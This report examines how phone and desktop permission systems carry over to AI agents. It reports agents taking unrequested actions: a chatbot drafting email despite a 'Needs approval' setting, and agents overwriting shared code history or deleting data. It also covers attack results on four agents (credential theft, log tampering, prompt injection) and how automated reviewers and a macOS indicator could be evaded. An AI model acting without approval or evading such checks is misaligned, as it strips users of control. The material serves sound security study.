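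Earlier research had identified 12 permissions, including those for location, text messages and browsing history, as sensitive enough to justify a prompt during use. Apps requested these permissions 213 times an hour per person. About half of the requests exposed sensitive data, so prompting only for those would still have overwhelmed users.

The phones also took screenshots at a sample of these moments. At the end of the week, participants looked at the screenshots, learned what the app had requested, and said whether they would have blocked it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. Their usual reason was that the request seemed irrelevant to the app's purpose. They would have blocked 43% of requests from apps they couldn't see, compared with 29% from visible ones.

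Wijesekera and colleagues then checked whether a person's first answer predicted their next one. When the same person judged the same app and permission twice, the two answers agreed only 51.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app was also in the same state, visible or hidden, both times. A permission that covers an app in all circumstances therefore allows many uses the device's owner would refuse.

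Participants chose what they would have blocked after the week was over, so they didn't have to live with the effects. Blocking can disrupt apps on a phone in use. An earlier tool that withheld data from apps disrupted a third of those its developers tested. Participants may also have misjudged what an app needed. Among the requests they wanted to block, they had correctly guessed the purpose from the screenshot only 24% of the time. The study shows how much access its 36 participants considered unwanted, but not how much of that access harmed them.

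### Prompts during use on Android and iOS

Android 6, released in 2015, replaced the list with runtime permissions for the more sensitive resources. The app requests access when it first needs a resource, so a user who has just pressed a microphone button can guess why the request appears.

Apple's iOS already worked this way for data such as location, contacts and photos. It keeps each app in a container with its own files, and an app can't read another's container or operate another app's screen. Users have no equivalent of sudo to lift these limits. The design works when almost everything an app needs is either in its container or behind one of a few prompts, which is largely true of a game or a weather app. An agent that works across apps needs the access that the containers prevent, so on an iPhone it depends on whatever connections Apple and other developers provide.

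The largest of these field studies, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), tracked runtime prompts on people's own phones. Its 1,719 participants, in 10 countries and regions, ran a monitoring app for 30 days, which recorded about 36,000 decisions, roughly 21 per person. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected. They denied 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation from the app and 7.1% of those that came with one.

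Some of that difference may come from the way apps ask. Many show their own explanation first and call up the Android prompt only if the user agrees. A refusal at the first step never reaches Android, so the count of denials comes out too low. Cao and colleagues tracked clicks on the apps' own dialogs to estimate the size of this undercount. Their participants had also accepted $10 to let a research app monitor their decisions, which people who guard their privacy closely might not do. The study also couldn't show whether people chose well.

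A convincing explanation would make users more willing to approve an agent's request, whether or not the explanation was true. App developers write their explanations in advance, yet an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, which Cao and colleagues cite, found that a significant share of the stated purposes were incorrect. An agent writes its explanation when it makes the request, from a prompt that may already contain a stranger's instructions.

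### Permissions that grow and permissions that stay

Runtime prompts don't cover every permission an app gains. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission, the app can gain others in the same group without asking. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examined 2.24 million apps for which an archive held more than one version. In 17% of them, a later version gained permissions this way, and tests on a phone confirmed that Android 16 still allows it. Apps that many virus scanners flagged as malicious had 1.35 times the odds of gaining permissions silently. Most of the apps that did so were not malicious, however, so the behavior alone is a poor sign of bad intent. The study counted apps and doesn't show how many people were affected.

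The same analysis found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could obtain data such as contacts, text messages or medical records through access the user had approved for the other, without any prompt. Agents that pass work to other agents can expose data in the same way.

Few people remove permissions they have granted. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of app developers and users, 57.9% of the users said they had no idea how to remove one. Android had recently begun automatically revoking unused permissions, but none of the participants mentioned it, and iOS had no automatic removal at the time. These self-reports are weak evidence of what users could do if they tried. Still, a permission that expires automatically doesn't depend on anyone remembering it, and expiry suits agents because their tasks, unlike an app's usefulness, have a natural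 end.

### macOS before 2026

The Mac combines the Unix and iPhone models. Apps from Apple's store run in containers. Apps distributed elsewhere can run without one, in which case they start with most of the user's own authority. In 2012 Apple began requiring Mac apps to get the user's permission before reading contacts, and it later did the same for calendars. It extended the prompts to the camera and microphone in 2018, and to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders in 2019. Full Disk Access, which opens most protected data including mail and messages, has no ordinary prompt, so the user has to find it in the settings and switch it on for each app.

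These permissions are designed on the assumption that the app requesting access is the program doing the work. When someone types a command into Terminal, macOS attributes the command's requests to Terminal. A programmer who once gave Terminal Full Disk Access to run a backup has given it to every command that runs there, including those run by an agent she installs a year later. macOS shows no prompt for the agent because Terminal already has access.

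### How an agent differs from an app

Phone permissions work as well as they do because an app has a fairly fixed purpose, can declare in advance what access it needs, and keeps the same identity. A person who sees a torch app ask for her contacts can tell that something is wrong. Participants in Wijesekera and colleagues' study reasoned the same way when they objected to requests that didn't fit the app's purpose.

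An agent's purpose is whatever task the user types, and the access it needs becomes clear only as it works. Halfway through the inbox, the receipts agent may find that one shop sends a link instead of an attachment, so it needs the web. Another receipt may be in a password-protected file, so it needs the password. Nobody could have listed these needs at installation. Neither request looks strange, so the user can't rely on the kind of mismatch between purpose and request that made the torch app suspicious.

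The difference between apps and agents is partly one of degree. Web browsers and terminals also do whatever their users ask, and permission systems have never handled them well. Apps also change, and some gain permissions without telling the user. But an app's code stays the same between updates, while an agent given the same task twice may take different steps.

Prompt injection also makes an agent's identity unstable. An app follows its developer's code when it reads an email. After a successful prompt injection, an agent is still the same program with the same name in the settings menu, but it follows an attacker's instructions. Any permissions the user gave it before it opened the message remain valid.

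Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that are each permitted. Suppose a user lets an agent read her mail and write to her Receipts folder, which she shares with her accountant. If the agent copies a medical letter from her mail into that folder, the accountant can read it. Even a system that checks every access would allow this if it checks each one separately, because the agent has permission to read the letter and to write to the folder.

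The number of routes data can take through an agent grows faster than the number of permissions. If an agent can read from five places and write to four, the user has granted nine permissions, but data can travel along 5 × 4 = 20 routes. Adding one more place to write takes a single approval and opens five more routes. A prompt that names only the new destination leaves out the five sources whose data could now reach it.

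Apps can also combine permissions. Android lets an app with access to contacts and the internet upload the whole address book. But an app's developer has to build that combination in, where a reviewer can look for it, whereas an agent may first combine its permissions during a task. Preventing such combinations would require confinement, which none of the older permission systems provides for a program that already has both kinds of access.

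### What carries over from operating systems

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that agent developers can borrow most of their protections from operating systems. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, the agent software to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the text the model is working from to memory. In their view, agent software should stay secure even when the model is tricked, just as an operating system must when its user is tricked.

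Isolation carries over to agents most directly. A sandbox can enclose the agent's tools or the whole agent. Pirch and colleagues also want isolation inside the agent, so that each tool call receives only the data it needs. For the receipts task, a step with no other access could read one email and return a date, a shop and an amount. An instruction hidden in the email would have to fit into those three fields to reach the step that handles files. None of the four agents they examined isolates its steps like this.

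Declared permissions are harder to carry over to agents. Users extend OpenClaw and similar agents with "skills", which other people write and which sometimes include programs. Pirch and colleagues propose that each skill declare what it needs, as an Android app does, so that a weather skill couldn't read private email. The agent software would check the declaration at every tool call. But a skill is mostly a description of how to do something, and the model decides which tools to call as it goes, so the declaration can limit the calls but can't show in advance which ones the model will make. When two skills share one prompt, the software also has to determine which skill's permissions apply to each call.

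Temporary elevation, as in sudo, would let an agent work with few rights and gain more for a particular step. A five-minute grant is too long for a program that can make hundreds of tool calls from one request, so the extra rights should probably last for one action. But the user would then face repeated prompts, and Pirch and colleagues expect the approval fatigue and overly generous grants seen on phones to recur with agents.

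Processors can mark a region of memory as data, so that code an attacker slips into it can't run. Language models don't yet have a reliable equivalent for text, so Pirch and colleagues want to label untrusted text with its origin and have software outside the model check what the agent does with it.

The researchers ran 16 attacks on four open-source agents, using mostly default settings, to see what current agents lack. They ran each agent in a virtual machine and reset it before every test, while a monitor in the kernel checked for the forbidden event. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Some attacks didn't apply to agents without the relevant feature.

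| Agent | Design | Attacks that applied | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 16 |
| IronClaw | Security first, with sandboxed tools | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | Small code base, with its optional sandbox on | 15 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 16 | 11 |

Sandboxes made the clearest difference. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as credentials and the agent's own code. All five worked on OpenClaw, one worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot. No agent prevented one user from extracting another user's data, and none refused to send messages to outsiders. Most kept logs that an attacker could alter, so an attacker might erase the record of the attack.

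The totals overstate the danger to someone who uses an agent alone. Eleven of the 16 attacks began with a message from a person who was allowed to talk to the agent. On a laptop where only the owner can do that, an attacker would need another method, such as prompt injection. The results also depended on the model, which in the main tests was Qwen3.5, an open model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 5 attacks worked on OpenClaw instead of 16, although to save money the researchers limited how much they adapted the attacks. On IronClaw, the number fell only from 7 to 6. A more cautious model made up for some of OpenClaw's missing limits, but a user who relies on the model's caution has no protection when the model is wrong.

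### The models compared

The older systems differ most in what they protect against. Unix permissions protect against other users, UAC against programs that try to change the computer, and phone permissions against every app. An agent needs to start with little access, as phone apps do, and its approvals need to be short-lived, like UAC's. It also needs a limit on where data may go after the agent has read it, which none of the older prompts offers.

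| Model | Starting access | Time of request | Scope | Duration | Revocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix with sudo | Everything the user's account can reach | When the user types "sudo" | One command, usually with root's full power | The command, with no new password for five minutes | The ticket expires or the user deletes it | Kernel, by account |
| Windows UAC | The user's own files and ordinary rights | When a program needs administrator rights | One running program, with full administrator rights | Until the program closes | The user closes the program | Windows, by the program's token |
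| Android before version 6 | The app's own files | At installation | Every permission on the list | As long as the app stays installed | The user removes the app | Android, by app |
| Android from version 6 | The app's own files and low-risk permissions | At first use | One group of permissions for one app | Usually until someone withdraws it | In settings, and later automatic for unused apps | Android, by app |
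| iOS | The app's own container | At first use | One kind of data for one app | Usually until the user withdraws it | In settings | iOS, by app |
| macOS before 2026 | Most of the user's files, unless the app runs in a container | At first use, or in settings for Full Disk Access | One folder or kind of data, or nearly everything | Usually until the user withdraws it | In settings | macOS, by the app it holds responsible |
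| What an agent needs | Its own identity and no user data | At the start of a task, and again if the task outgrows the grant | Named files, messages and functions, and the places data may go | The task, or one action if it is hard to undo | Automatic when the task ends, with a way to stop sooner | Software outside the model, checking sequences as well as single actions |

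## What current platforms and agents allow by default

Apple, Microsoft and Google have begun to change their permission systems to account for agents, and the companies that make agents have added their own permissions. Several of these rules exist only in test versions, and any of them can change with the next update, so each description here is accurate only as of its date.

### macOS 27 refuses without asking

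On a Mac, a container can belong to one app or to a group of apps from the same developer. In macOS 15, when an app tried to open another developer's container, a prompt let the user decide whether to allow it. macOS 27 blocks the attempt without a prompt. Apple's release note, quoted in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, describes such attempts as "denied by default" and says users can change this in the Privacy & Security settings.

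This is default deny in the strict sense, and it can't cause approval fatigue because nobody has to approve anything. But nobody learns of the refusal either. macOS still gives the program a normal-looking address for the container, and when the program tries to read a file there, the failure looks like a missing file. Suppose a shop's app stores receipts in its own container. An agent looking for them might find nothing and tell the user there were no receipts. The user would then have no reason to open the settings page that could fix the problem.

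She can also pick a file herself in the "open" window, which gives the app access to that file without changing the settings. This is close to least privilege for a few receipts, but it doesn't help an agent that has to find the files itself.

The restriction applies between apps from different developers, so apps from one company can still share data. If a company makes both a popular messaging app and an agent, the restriction doesn't stop its agent from reading the app's messages, but a small developer's agent can't read them unless the user changes a setting.

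*Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes two further changes Apple made in macOS 27. One extends the protection that containers get to the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps that don't use containers. Terminal, for example, could no longer open the folder where Firefox keeps its user's profile. The other moves the database of privacy permissions to a place that apps with Full Disk Access can't change. Previously, an attacker who took over such an app could have edited its permissions.

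Some agents run as bare commands, without the identifier macOS uses to recognise an app. Apple's stopgap for such programs is temporary Full Disk Access, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. A user who grants this to get past one narrow restriction gives the agent access to nearly everything on the disk.

### Full Disk Access and the 27.3 test versions

Apple created Full Disk Access so that backup programs could copy a whole disk. In October 2026 it warned that some developers' apps were using the permission to reach people's documents, mail, chats and browsing records, and that those people might not realise what they had agreed to. It said that more autonomous agents would make this worse, and that an app with access to someone's messages also exposes the people they write to. The notice set out planned controls but no rules. *Apple tightens macOS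 disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Apple gave no date for the controls and no detail of how they would work.

In the second test version of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, Apple split the Device Control and Data Access switch in two, according to a description quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). The single switch had let an app read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. One part, Accessibility, is now for assistive technology such as screen readers. The other, System & App Protection Override, is for programs that automate other apps, and it lets the user choose which apps a program may control, for example Mail but not Messages.

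That is an improvement for the receipts agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do within an app. macOS grants control of Mail as a whole, so an agent that has permission to open a receipt there can also send a message or empty the inbox.

Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, describes a new indicator that shows when one app is controlling another. Early testers complained that it appeared in the menu bar whenever an app did this and that they couldn't dismiss it. One found it especially annoying with window managers, which rearrange windows constantly. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, mentions a report of a typed command that turns the indicator off. If the command works without a password, an agent with shell access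 could presumably run it.

Full Disk Access remains, but it takes more effort to grant. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) lists the steps. When the user adds an app, the default button is "Choose Folders". If she clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead, she has to press a red button for each type of data the app could reach, press another button to turn the access on, enter her password, and confirm once more. Afterwards, a red stop sign stays next to the app in the settings.

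The narrower choice is awkward to use because an app cannot tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has granted. The developer of the receipts agent has to write instructions that send the user to the settings page, and hope she picks the right folder. Tsai points out that this takes more steps than before. Because the more careful choice is also confusing, some users will probably press the red buttons just to make the agent work.

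The third test version, in December, added Private Folders, which lets apps request access to particular protected folders instead of Full Disk Access. When an app asks for the folder that holds the user's mail, a window shows the number of emails in it and the age of the oldest. According to *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026), the window also explains that the app could read, change, delete and export everything there, including messages that arrive later. Network drives and removable disks have their own prompts. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) presents the feature as part of Apple's effort to limit what AI automation tools can access.

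A count of emails is more concrete than the warnings that puzzled Android users in 2012, and the line about future messages corrects a natural misunderstanding. But the figure of 40,000 emails shows only how much the app could read, not whether it will misuse that access. Users also still have to allow or deny access to the whole folder, so an agent that reads mail from the disk to find receipts gets the entire mailbox, including medical letters.

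### Who keeps the old treatment

Backup programs need access to more than a few chosen folders, and a screen reader that needed permission to read each app would be useless to a blind person. Apple therefore lets developers of disk backup and assistive apps apply for an entitlement, a special right it grants to a particular app, so that new users can set up the app as they would have before 27.3. For now, known apps of these kinds keep their old behaviour even if their developers don't apply.

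The exemption is sensible, but it depends on sorting apps by purpose, and an agent's purpose changes with what the user asks it to do. An agent is assistive technology when it operates a computer for someone who can't use a mouse, but other people might use the same agent to file receipts, so Apple has to decide whether to classify it as assistive technology.

Viticci has some sympathy with the argument that Apple benefits from discouraging access for rival agents, since its own Siri AI has comparable access without going through the same permission steps or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. The European dispute over the iPhone concerns the same kind of self-preference. Viticci still prefers the new system to the old one, because experienced users can click through the warnings and people who don't trust an AI company with their whole disk may now try its agent in one folder. By that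 reasoning, a restriction can increase the use of agents, provided their developers support it.

The old treatment also continues for everyone who has already granted access. Apple's notice to developers states that all permissions users granted earlier "will remain in effect". *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* (Bergmann, 2026) advises readers who have tried several agents in recent months to check their settings, because the new options apply only to new installations.

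Carrying over old grants avoids breaking millions of working setups at once, including backups that would otherwise fail unnoticed. But it also leaves the most exposed users with the least protection. People who gave an agent Full Disk Access in the summer of 2026 used the old, less informative switch, and few of them are likely to revoke that access, given the earlier evidence that most users don't know how to remove a permission. The same is true of programmers who once gave Terminal full access. Apple could have asked each user once, after the update, whether to keep or narrow each broad grant.

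None of this had reached ordinary users by early December. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) expected the final release later that month. MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026) reported that Apple gave developers the release candidate, the version that goes to the public if no further bugs appear, on 7 December. Macs on version 27.2 still have the single switch for device control.

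### Windows gives the agent its own account

Microsoft's approach is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of a principal requires. In November 2025 it began testing an "agent workspace" with volunteers, a separate Windows session where an agent can work while the user continues in her own. The agent runs under its own standard account, without administrator rights, so Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and apply different limits to them. According to Microsoft's support page on experimental agentic features, the workspace is off until an administrator turns it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the machine.

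The first version lost much of the advantage because, once the feature was on, agents could read and write in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft's own page warned that text in a document or on the screen could hijack an agent, and critics objected to giving agents open access to people's files despite that risk. In December 2025 Microsoft changed the rules so that each agent needs the user's consent to access the folders. The user can always allow access, have the agent ask every time, or refuse.

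The consent covers all six folders together, so an agent that needs one folder of receipts inside Documents also gets access to the family videos. On many home computers, those six folders hold nearly everything the owner would mind losing. Browser data and saved keys are mostly stored elsewhere in the user's profile, so the separate account protects those. Microsoft called all of this a preview, and the rules may differ in a finished version.

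### Android and the apps that refused an agent

Android has long had an interface that lets screen readers and similar tools read the screen and press buttons in other apps. It is the obvious route for an agent from an outside developer, but in late 2025 Google revised its Play Store policy to bar apps from using it to plan and carry out actions autonomously. Android itself still allows this use, so an app from outside the Play Store can ask the user for permission to use the interface.

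Gemini doesn't need that interface. Google introduced screen automation for Gemini in February 2026, on the newest Samsung and Google phones. The assistant worked in a separate window, in a few apps for ordering food, groceries and rides. It started only on the user's command, and the user could watch it and stop it at any point. These limits are sensible, but they apply only to Google's own assistant until the European measures open this route to certified rivals.

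App makers can also restrict agents by default, as ByteDance found in China. In December 2025 it previewed a phone assistant, based on its chatbot Doubao, on a ZTE handset. The assistant had a system-level permission to simulate taps, so it could work in any app without the app maker's cooperation. Within days users reported that WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, was logging them out when the assistant operated it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking any special action and pointed to its existing security controls. Users ran into similar obstacles in Alibaba's shopping and payment apps. ByteDance then withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and restricted its use in banking and payment apps and in some games.

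The security explanation is plausible because an app can't easily tell an authorised assistant from malware that simulates taps. Tencent and Alibaba also compete with ByteDance, so they have reason to keep its assistant from coming between them and their users. Pattison and colleagues' transparency principle would have required both sides to disclose enough for outsiders to judge whether a narrower limit, such as confirmation before each payment, would have worked.

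### Twenty-one proposals for user permissions

Within the limits set by platform rules, the agent's own software determines what the user can allow or forbid. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), University of Washington computer scientists Michael and Roesner compared what researchers have proposed for these controls with what five commercial products offered. They looked only at systems that let each user set their own rules. Their example of a travel-booking agent shows why a single rule doesn't suit everyone. A rule that allows passport details to be sent only to recognised airlines would hinder a user who books through a specialist agency, but would be too permissive for a user who never wants to share them.

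The review covers 21 proposals that described a concrete system for agents with tools, selected from 30 collected between April and early June 2026 by following citations from well-known papers. Eight of the 21 had passed peer review, twelve were preprints, and one was an open-source program without a paper.

Any such system has to take in what the user wants, turn that into a rule that software can apply, and check the agent's actions against the rule. For the receipts task, a user might type "only touch receipts", choose from a fixed list such as "always", "once" and "never", or write a precise rule in a small programming language. Some systems have a model predict a suitable rule from the request instead of asking the user.

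Michael and Roesner found three aims that kept recurring:

| Aim | Proposals that pursue it | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Little work for the user | 12 | Rules in plain language, or rules that a model predicts |
| Precisely defined rules | 11 | Labels for private and public data, or a formal rule language |
| Deterministic enforcement | 12 | Fixed code, or the user's own decision, checks each action |

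None of the 21 proposals fully achieves all three aims. Of the twelve that save the user work, five also enforce their rules deterministically and two define them formally, but none does both. Michael and Roesner take the overlaps between pairs of aims as a sign that one system could achieve all three. They may be right, but the combination is hard. Plain language is easy for the user because it is vague, and something has to resolve that vagueness before fixed code can apply the rule. A language model doing this can misread "receipts" to include every message from the bank, and the code will then enforce the wrong rule every time.

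Label-based proposals address the problem of the medical letter in the earlier example. If the mailbox is labeled private and the folder the user shares with her accountant is labeled public, the software refuses to copy anything from the mailbox to the folder. It would refuse to copy the receipts too, so someone has to define an exception. Michael and Roesner report that in practice users can often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools, so somebody else has to set the most important labels.

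The proposals are weakest at letting users revise their decisions. A person who lets an agent open an attachment once may not want that permission to apply forever, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly let the user change or withdraw a permission later. Two of those six allow it only between sessions, so the user can't change a permission during a long task. Two other proposed systems learn from the user's choices but offer no way to undo what they learned.

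None of the projects has proved that its enforcement code does what it should. Michael and Roesner think this would be worth the effort, because that code is a small part of an agent and the rest would then not need to be trusted. Six proposals don't specify what attack they are meant to withstand, and only one covers the possibility that the user might want to keep data from the agent's own provider. The second omission matters on a personal device because an agent whose model runs in the cloud sends the provider whatever it reads.

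### Walkthroughs of five commercial agents

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner set up five products with fresh accounts on clean machines or browsers. Two of them, Claude Cowork and Codex, run on the user's computer. The others were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots with connected accounts, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine. If a product let them grant permissions, they granted a small one, such as access to a test Gmail account or one folder, and asked for a task that needed it. Then they repeated the task under every available setting, withdrew the permission, and checked whether the agent still had access.

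| Product | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Approval of each action | They found no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | No permissions | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, on request | Old sessions kept their access |
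| Codex | Approval by the user, or an automated reviewer | The reviewer was off by default and covered the whole session |

The products tended either to ask the user constantly, which gives her control but can cause approval fatigue, or to leave the decision to a model whose reasoning she couldn't see or adjust. Hardly any used fixed rules that the user writes once and code then applies, although this was the most common approach in the research.

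The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that the request required no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the product works, but the log is stronger evidence, and the researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could rule out the behaviour only by blocking the tool altogether.

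The "Needs approval" label is misleading, even if many people would be glad to skip the prompt for a low-risk draft they had just requested. A user who selects it believes she will see each action before it happens, and she may connect a more sensitive account because of it. Codex handled this better by making its automated reviewer a visible setting that the user had to turn on and could turn off, although she couldn't have it review one tool and keep the decision about another for herself.

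OpenAI's safety checks also blocked an action the user had requested. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email that imitated a prompt injection, it refused. This is the less risky kind of mistake, but the user still can't predict or overrule the decision.

Withdrawing access was difficult in Cowork. New sessions started without the permissions of earlier ones, but old sessions stayed in the app's history. If a user reopened one, it still had the access she had given it, including permission to delete files, although the app's warning had suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, she could end that access permanently only through the operating system, if it offered a way, or by removing the app. For some products, a platform's permission page is therefore the only place to withdraw access permanently without removing the app.

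The walkthroughs have limits. Because the software is closed, the researchers could observe only what a user sees and, for Claude, the log. A product that relies on a model may also behave differently on another day. Five products from two companies are a narrow sample, though Michael and Roesner cite a separate survey of 18 web agents that found coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for withdrawing them. The most important limit is that the results describe the products of mid-2026. Anthropic has since moved the default in Claude Code, which was not one of the five, towards automated review.

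### Where each product stands

Measured against the five possible defaults, most products are strict until the user turns the agent on and loose afterward. The first column lists the restrictions that apply before the user does anything, and the second lists those that remain once she has turned the agent on.

| Product and date | At the start | Once the user turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| macOS 27.2, Full Disk Access | Switched off | Almost no limit on the user's files |
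| macOS 27.3, release candidate, December 2026 | Switched off | Limited to chosen folders or apps, with approval each time as an option, unless she bypasses the protections |
| Windows agent workspace, preview, December 2025 | Switched off for the whole machine | Limited to six folders, with consent for each agent |
| Gemini screen automation, February 2026 | Available in a few apps | Limited to those apps, with approval before a purchase |
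| Doubao phone assistant, after the changes of December 2025 | Not available in WeChat, restricted in financial apps | Wide control of other apps |
| Claude Cowork, screen control | Not available on Team and Enterprise plans, otherwise switched off | Approval for each app, with some sensitive apps blocked |
| Claude Cowork, files, mid-2026 | No folders until the user grants one | Limited to granted folders, with approval before deleting |
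| Codex, mid-2026 | Limited to certain folders, with approval for other actions | Automated reviewer for the whole session, if she chooses it |
| Claude chatbot, mid-2026 | Approval, sometimes replaced by an automated reviewer | No prompts for permissions set to "Always allow" |
| ChatGPT chat mode, mid-2026 | Approval for each action | The same |
| ChatGPT agent mode, mid-2026 | None of the five that the user can set | The same, in a remote browser |

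## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Many of the products in the last table rely on human approval, which protects the user only if she refuses the requests she should refuse. Few people read Android's permission lists. A prompt about a single action might be easier to judge than a list, but agents ask far more often than apps do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. It adds that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce approval fatigue.

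### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

As with the Windows prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose two of every 100 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 98 and refuse the two dangerous ones, while someone who always clicked "allow" would approve all 100. Their approval rates differ by only two percentage points, so telling them apart requires looking at which requests they refuse.

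Other data from the same product are better evidence of approval fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve every dialog. But they may reject a plan only because they want the work done another way, which is a different judgement from whether a command is safe.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The rules remove mostly routine prompts, so the remaining prompts probably cover riskier actions on average, which makes it harder to explain the 97% by safe requests alone.

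*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a developer shouldn't treat them as permission to stop asking. People who read prompts carefully can also approve the wrong thing, because prompts tend to show a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it allows whatever the script contains.

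### Testing 1,053 people with a dangerous command

To test whether people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about permissions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed.

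The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
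| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that a person would have added little as a second check. If either the person or the reviewer could veto a command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. Testers also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, refusing only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue with agents, though the testers who answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would therefore have helped only a little.

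The testers were probably less careful than they would be at home, because they had no files to lose, the vendor was paying them to get through a task, and they could assume that a research company wouldn't let them wreck anything. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. A paid simulation can't show how often people approve dangerous actions on their own computers, how their habits change over months of use, or how much harm results. The comparison with the reviewer is more reliable than the absolute numbers, since both judged the same commands. But Anthropic doesn't explain who chose those commands, and a set that resembled the reviewer's list of forbidden actions would have favoured the reviewer.

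Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. "Serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. These were real projects, but users chose their own approval mode rather than being assigned one, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

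### The automated reviewer's mistakes

According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the reviewer, a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive what the agent has read, which keeps most injected instructions away from it.

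The second model works in two stages. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
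| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass cuts wrongful blocks by a factor of about 20 but lets through more than twice as much overreach. The miss rate for overreach is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned.

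The test with 1,053 people has no matching figure for how often the reviewer blocked harmless actions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the 89% means little unless the reviewer also lets harmless actions through. The earlier 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks suggests that it does, at least for programmers at Anthropic. Even at that rate, if wrongful blocks occur at random, a session with 100 actions has about a one in three chance of at least one. The agent usually finds another way to proceed after a block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

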